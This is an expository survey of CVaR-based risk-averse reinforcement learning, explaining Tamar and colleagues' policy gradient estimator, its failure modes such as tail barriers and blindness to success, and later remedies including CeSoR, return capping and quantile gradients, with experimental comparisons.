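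Under these conditions the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of CVaR, which may be far from the best policy. The experiments used a constant step size and a constant batch size, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Importance sampling

When α is small, almost all trajectories in a batch lie above the threshold. Tamar and colleagues therefore proposed using importance sampling, in this case by simulating a harsher environment where bad trajectories are more common and then correcting for the change.

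A simulator works one transition at a time, but whether an outcome is bad depends on the total reward over an episode. They therefore use an approximate value function Ṽ(s), which estimates how much reward the agent will still collect from state s. The altered simulator multiplies the probability of each possible next state s′ by exp(−ωṼ(s′)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger ω makes low-value states more likely.

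Suppose the next state has a 0.9 probability of being good (value 1) and a 0.1 probability of being bad (value 0). At ω = 2.2, the two become about equally likely. Each bad transition then gets weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each good one gets weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weight of a trajectory is the product of these weights over all its steps. The policy's probabilities cancel because the agent follows the same policy in both environments.

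The threshold needs the same correction. The algorithm sorts the trajectories from worst to best, adds up their weights, divided by N, until the total reaches α, and takes the return at that point as the VaR. (The paper's formula includes the division by N, but its pseudocode omits it. Without the division, a single trajectory of weight 0.2 would be enough to reach α = 0.01.) The algorithm also multiplies each term of the gradient estimate by its trajectory's weight.

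The remaining choice is ω. With no tilt, the simulator produces too few bad trajectories, but a strong tilt makes the products of ratios vary so much over a long episode that a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. Tamar and colleagues draw a separate set of trajectories from the original simulator and choose the ω that minimises the estimated variance of the gradient.

The scheme needs a simulator whose transition probabilities the user can change, and the user must know how those probabilities changed to compute the corrections. These requirements are easy to meet in a computer game, where the program draws the next piece from a known distribution, but impossible to meet when an agent learns directly from a physical system or a real market.

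### Tetris

Tamar and colleagues tested both estimators on Tetris with the standard 10 by 20 board and seven pieces. They changed the scoring so that clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, and they ended every game after 1,000 steps. Clearing four lines together earned four times as much as clearing them one at a time, but a player who waits to do so lets the stack grow and risks losing early. The step limit strengthened this trade-off.

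The policy chose each placement with a probability that depended on a weighted sum of board features, with weights θ. The experiment compared GCVaR, using α = 0.05 and N = 1,000, with the ordinary policy gradient, which maximises the mean and used the average return as its baseline. Both started from the same policy, which had already been trained for several iterations with the ordinary policy gradient, and ran until they had roughly converged.

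The GCVaR policy had a lower average score and a higher CVaR. In 10,000 test games with each final policy, it had fewer very low scores. The two sets of weights differed most on wells, which are vertical gaps with filled cells on both sides. Filling a deep well with a long piece can score many points, but the stack grows higher in the meantime. GCVaR put a more negative weight on wells, so its policy tended to avoid them.

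This is good evidence that the estimator works on a problem with far too many states for dynamic programming. The difference in behaviour also makes sense to anyone who has played the game. However, GCVaR was compared only with a method that has a different goal, so the experiment couldn't show whether GCVaR finds a high CVaR efficiently. Tamar and colleagues noted that the best Tetris scores of the time came from another family of methods, modified policy iteration, and said they weren't trying to beat them.

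Another test compared GCVaR with and without importance sampling at α = 0.01 and N = 200. They used the policy's weighted sum of features as the value function, taking its highest value over the available placements. They chose ω from games played by the initial policy. GCVaR converged significantly faster with importance sampling because its gradient estimates were less noisy. Plain GCVaR was at a severe disadvantage because αN was only 2. As in the batch of ten, at most one trajectory per update had a non-zero weight, so at least 199 of the 200 games were unused.

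### From CVaR to all coherent risk measures

Later in 2015, Tamar, Chow and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, extended the approach to a whole class of measures. Their paper works with costs. In terms of returns, a risk measure assigns a value to each random return, with higher being better, and it is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- If one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, its value is at least as high.
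- Adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to the value.
- Doubling every payment doubles the value, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- A mixture of two investments is worth at least the same mixture of their separate values, so diversifying never hurts.

CVaR meets all four. The mean minus the standard deviation fails the first. A free ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so its value is −2 and it ranks below having no ticket. VaR fails the last, as Hong and Liu also point out. Suppose two independent bonds each lose 10 with probability 0.04 and otherwise pay nothing. At α = 0.05, the VaR of either bond is 0. A portfolio made up of half of each bond loses at least 5 with probability 0.078, so its VaR is −5.

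A known theorem says that a risk measure is coherent exactly when, like CVaR, it equals the lowest mean that an adversary could produce by reweighting the outcomes within some fixed convex set of reweightings. Tamar and colleagues applied the envelope theorem to this problem, which allows the adversary's best weights ξ to stay fixed during differentiation. When the limits on the weights don't depend on the policy, the result is

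E[ξ (R − λ) z],

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the new probabilities sum to 1. Other limits add further terms. For CVaR, ξ is 1/α below the threshold and 0 above it, and λ is the VaR, so the general formula reproduces the earlier one, baseline included.

This proof also covers discrete returns, such as Tetris scores, which the earlier theorem excluded. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a gamble on 3 or 0, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1 − p, where p is the probability of gambling. At p = 0.5, its gradient with respect to the logit is −0.25. Only the outcome 0 lies below the VaR of 1. It has probability 0.25, a shortfall of 1 and a score of 0.5, so the formula also gives 2 × 0.25 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.25.

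When a measure's worst-case weights have no known formula, the agent can compute them by solving a convex optimisation problem on each batch. For CVaR, this performed about as well as the explicit formula. In *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) object that this optimisation problem has one variable per trajectory, and that the guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite samples. They studied expectiles, a coherent generalisation of the mean that penalises squared errors more heavily on one side than on the other. Their estimator computes only one number per batch, and its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N.

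Tamar and colleagues illustrated the choice of measure with an agent that picks one of three assets. The first two have normal returns, and the third has a Pareto return, which is never below 1 but occasionally very large. The semideviation in the last column is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, with outcomes above the mean counting as zero.

| Asset | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus semideviation |
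| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, cautious | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Normal, volatile | 4 | 6 | −2 | −0.24 |
| Pareto | 3 | infinite | −∞ | 1.64 |

The agent that maximised the mean learned to pick the volatile asset. The agent trained with the 2012 algorithm on the mean minus the standard deviation picked the less volatile one, although the Pareto asset has a higher chance than that asset of exceeding any given return. Replacing the standard deviation with the semideviation gives a coherent risk measure, and the agent trained on it picked the Pareto asset.

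The same paper treats dynamic risk, which applies the risk measure at every step instead of once to the total return. This makes dynamic programming work again. The best policy then needs only the current state, whereas the best policy for the CVaR of the total return may also depend on the reward so far. But the gradient requires trajectories from an environment with the adversary's transition probabilities, and the algorithm needs a simulator that can draw several next states from each state. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, avoid both requirements with a substitute gradient that uses ordinary transitions. They prove that following this gradient leads to the optimal policy in finite problems when the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action and the risk-adjusted values are exact.

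## Where the CVaR estimator fails and how later methods repair it

GCVaR gives the correct gradient of CVaR when batches are large enough, but agents trained with it learn nothing useful in several simple tasks. Mannor, Ido Greenberg, Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh explained why in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main critique of GCVaR.

### Wasted trajectories and negative weights

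GCVaR ignores every trajectory above the threshold, which at α = 0.05 is 950 of every 1,000. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if the agent could draw trajectories directly from the worst fraction α, and knew the threshold exactly, the variance of its gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its usual value. At α = 0.05, a twentieth of the trajectories would give the same precision.

None of the remaining trajectories has a positive weight, so GCVaR discourages bad trajectories but never directly reinforces good ones. The others become more likely because probabilities sum to 1, but by an amount that doesn't depend on their returns. Suppose an agent has one logit per action and picks a bad, a fair and an excellent action with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Only the bad action produces returns in the tail. A weight of −1 on a bad trajectory changes the three logits by −0.8, +0.7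 and +0.1. The fair action's logit rises seven times as much as the excellent action's because the agent already picks the fair action seven times as often.

Replacing the fair action with the excellent one leaves CVaR unchanged as long as the returns from both stay above the VaR, so even a perfect estimate of the gradient would not distinguish them.

### When the worst returns are all equal

If the worst fraction β of returns all have the same value, and β is larger than α, then the VaR equals that value. Every trajectory at the threshold has a weight of zero, and GCVaR discards all the others, so the gradient estimate is zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. Here too the objective itself is flat, because a small change in the policy still leaves more than a fraction α of episodes at the worst value.

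An agent can escape only if a batch happens to contain so few of the worst trajectories that the estimated threshold rises above their shared value. The probability of this happening at any point in the next n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, a batch contains 100 of the worst trajectories on average, but the agent needs a batch with fewer than 20 to escape. The probability of getting even one such batch in a million updates is below 10⁻⁷. Smaller batches make escape more likely. With N = 40, the agent needs fewer than two of the worst trajectories, which happens about once in 7,000 updates. Greenberg and colleagues called this problem blindness to success, because the agent may constantly produce good trajectories without ever learning from them.

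In 2015, Tamar and colleagues acknowledged that their theory didn't cover discrete rewards, but thought this mattered little in practice. They saw no problem in their Tetris experiments, where the scores were discrete. They also pointed out that adding arbitrarily small smooth noise to the total reward would make the theory apply.

Training on Tetris probably avoided the trap because the scores take many values and the starting policy could already play. The noise restores only a very weak gradient. Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and σ, and σ is smaller than the gaps between returns. The worst fraction α then consists of the failures with the lowest noise, and CVaR is σα/(2β) above the worst return, where β is the failure rate. With σ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, that is about 0.0003. Halving the failure rate doubles it to about 0.0006.

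The gradient points towards fewer failures, but its size is proportional to the noise, so at an ordinary step size, noise too small to affect performance also has almost no effect on learning. Rescaling the gradient would amplify its sampling error along with the signal. Until the failure rate falls below α, the gradient also does not distinguish an excellent way of succeeding from a mediocre one.

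### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a small navigation task to show the problem. The agent earns 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 for each of its first 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a payment drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. The long route avoids the zone.

The guard lowers the short route's expected return by only 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, so the short route has the higher mean. At α = 0.05, however, the short route's tail consists of the quarter of guard encounters with the largest penalties, which average about 76. The long route has a much higher CVaR. Even wandering without reaching the goal has a higher CVaR than the short route, because it loses only 32.

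The GCVaR agent took the long route in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%. In most updates, none of the worst episodes had reached the guard or the target. They all returned −32, so the gradient was zero. Starting from a policy trained on the mean, as in Tetris, does not help here, because such a policy already prefers the short route.

### The 2022 remedy

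CeSoR makes two changes. The first replaces α with a level α′ that starts at 1, where the objective is the ordinary mean, and falls linearly to α over the first 80% of training. This lets the agent learn from good trajectories while it is still discovering them. With α = 0.05, for example, the agent still learns from the worst 52.5% of episodes when training is 40% complete.

The second change is a sampler that controls the training conditions, such as how often the guard appears and how much it charges. After each batch, the sampler moves towards the conditions that produced the worst returns, but it still draws 20% of episodes from the original conditions. Weights correct for the difference between the sampled and original conditions, as in the 2015 importance sampling scheme, but this sampler keeps adapting as the policy changes.

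The agent needed both changes to learn the long route. With only the falling α′, it learned the short route, because the early objective is close to the mean. With only the sampler, it failed to learn from successful episodes, just as GCVaR did. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the sampler keeps the agent risk-averse while α′ is high. However, weights that exactly undo the oversampling leave the average gradient unchanged. The effect must therefore come from less noisy estimates or from clipping the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which leaves some of the oversampling uncorrected.

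In a second task, a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader makes 20 random decisions, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contain one. At α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its car kept a safer distance and avoided the rare collisions that the agent trained on the mean had. GCVaR did worse than the mean-trained agent even on CVaR. In a third task, the agent had to balance the cost of servers against waiting times. GCVaR ran eight servers at all times, while CeSoR ran five by default and reacted to peaks in demand.

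CeSoR requires at least partial control over the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible outside one, for instance by choosing when a car collects data. An agent without this control can't use the sampler, and the Guarded Maze shows that the falling α′ may not be enough by itself.

### Policies that remember the reward so far

An agent that maximises the mean needs to know only the current state, but one that maximises CVaR may also need to know how much it has already earned. Suppose a fair coin flip first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 2. The agent then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. At α = 0.5, every policy that ignores the flip has a CVaR of 1, however often it gambles. An agent that gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 1 after a 2 ends with 0 a quarter of the time and with 3 otherwise, so its CVaR is 1.5.

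Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding a running total of the rewards to the state is enough, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026). Once the VaR of the best policy is known, maximising CVaR is the same as maximising the average of min(R, VaR). In the example, that VaR is 3. After a 0, the agent is 3 short, and gambling earns 1.5 of that on average. After a 2, it is 1 short, which the sure 1 covers exactly.

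Tamar and colleagues knew of this result in 2015. Their gradient formula allows the policy to depend on the whole history, but their experiments used policies that depended only on the current state, and they reported that the results were still useful and sensible. This failure, unlike the others, comes from the choice of policy, and giving the agent its running total would fix it. Learning would still be difficult, because in Bäuerle and Ott's version of the problem the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, which makes it hard to tell which actions helped.

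### Spreading the objective over the episode

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every trajectory but replace returns above a cap C with C. They prove that if C is the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR. This holds because, for any policy, the worst fraction α of outcomes contributes at most α times the best possible CVaR to the average capped return, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α)C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits.

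The agent's reward at each step is the increase in its capped running total. With a cap of 3, rewards of 2 and then 5 become 2 and 1. This lets the agent use standard algorithms for maximising the mean. Mead and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update.

Nobody knows the correct cap, C, in advance. Mead and colleagues move C towards the VaR of recent batches but never let it fall below a fixed minimum. Without that minimum, C could settle at the worst return, and all capped returns would be equal. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum because it can't exceed the VaR of the best policy.

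They made the Guarded Maze harder by penalizing every step, so that wandering became worse than taking the short route. All six runs of their method learned the long route. GCVaR never reached the target in six runs. A version of PPO that used only the worst trajectories found the long route twice, the short route once and neither in the other three runs. But when the minimum cap was set to the theoretically correct value, their agent tended to settle on the short route. A lower cap gives full credit to any successful trip, however long, so the agent can still explore the long route.

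Muni and colleagues avoid guessing the cap by learning the value of each state for every threshold on a grid and then picking the best threshold. They also redistribute the final reward over the steps, and without discounting their formula gives exactly the same rewards as return capping. Their algorithm is guaranteed to converge, up to the error from the grid, and produces policies that depend on the reward so far. They tested it only on a small map where a robot had to avoid craters, using 5,000 grid values, and did not compare it with policy gradient methods.

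Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, multiply each reward by the probability, predicted at that step, that the episode will end in the worst fraction α. If two episodes are identical up to some step, their rewards up to that step get the same weights even if only one ends in the worst fraction, whereas GCVaR would use that episode and discard the other.

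The method has to learn these probabilities. It assumes that the policy depends only on the current state, so that the next state, the running total and the time are enough to predict them. It also assumes that no large share of episodes has a return exactly equal to the VaR. Otherwise, the error in the objective can be as large as the absolute value of the VaR times the probability of that return. If 90% of episodes return −32, this bound is 28.8, while the quantity the method estimates, α times CVaR, is only −1.6 at α = 0.05. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful in this case, which is also where GCVaR's gradient vanishes.

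*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) applies the idea to a method that learns the values of actions. The agent also takes into account its remaining distance from the threshold. Each training episode starts with a threshold drawn at random around the current best estimate, so the agent acts boldly in some episodes and cautiously in others. This randomness is meant to prevent blindness to success.

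### Mixing policies and adding quantiles

In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) mix two policies, with a weight that depends on the state, because many tasks call for caution only in some states. A driver on an empty motorway, for example, can drive normally. One policy maximises the mean return and learns from all the stored trajectories, while GCVaR trains the other policy and the weight. The first policy reaches the goal often enough that the tail of the return distribution is no longer flat.

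In a maze with one noisy cell, this agent learned the safe route while plain GCVaR failed. But Luo and colleagues had given it the policy with the best mean in advance, and most moves on the safe route matched that policy. In two simulated robot tasks, it was not given such a policy but still learned to move away from a noisy region, while GCVaR agents stayed near the starting point. Mixing can fail when avoiding risk and maximising the mean require opposite actions. Mead and colleagues tested it in a version of LunarLander where landing on the right gave 70 extra points plus noise, and the mixed policy converged to the one that maximises the mean.

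*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels between 0 and α. Its objective is a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. The two are equal, so the sum has the same optimum as CVaR alone, but the average can be learned step by step from every trajectory.

Their agent learns the quantiles of the future return in each state. Each episode starts with a level β drawn at random between 0 and α. In the simplest form, an action gets a weight of +β if the outcome is above the predicted β-quantile and −(1 − β) if it is below. At β = 0.05, these weights are +0.05 and −0.95. Good outcomes now directly reinforce the actions that led to them. The agent also adjusts the level during the episode, because after a large reward, the remaining rewards can be smaller and still give the same total return.

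Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. As a fallback, they shrink the weight on the quantile term to zero during training, so the method becomes plain GCVaR, which is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum.

### Results on the same tasks

Luo and Delage also ran the broadest comparison, with ten random seeds per method. The agent received random rewards in one cell of the maze, on the right side of the ground in LunarLander and on one side of the track in a pendulum-balancing task, so the risk-averse choice was to avoid these areas.

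| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | LunarLander, α = 0.2 | Pendulum, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCVaR | Failed | Slow to improve | Cautious but slow |
| Predictive reweighting | Improved, then failed | Failed | High return, not reliably cautious |
| Return capping | High return, safe route in some runs | High return, less cautious | High return, not reliably cautious |
| Policy mixing | Not tested | Slightly better than GCVaR | Faster than GCVaR, slower than the rest |
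| Quantile gradients | Safe route, quickly | Highest CVaR | High return and cautious |

Return capping used the correct cap in the maze, so a badly guessed cap can't explain why some runs missed the safe route. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of their comparison because it needs control over the environment's randomness. Luo and colleagues did compare CeSoR with policy mixing in 2024, but only on one task from the 2022 paper, so there is little evidence on how it ranks against the later methods.

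The small batches put GCVaR at a disadvantage. Each update used only 20 trajectories, so αN was 2 in the maze and at most one trajectory had a non-zero weight. The implementation matters for the other methods too. Return capping did better in Mead and colleagues' LunarLander tests than in Luo and Delage's, and learned to land well on the safe side. Mead and colleagues used PPO and set the minimum cap with the help of a policy trained to maximize the mean return. Training that policy took another 400,000 steps. Luo and Delage used a simpler policy gradient for nearly all the methods to keep the comparison fair.
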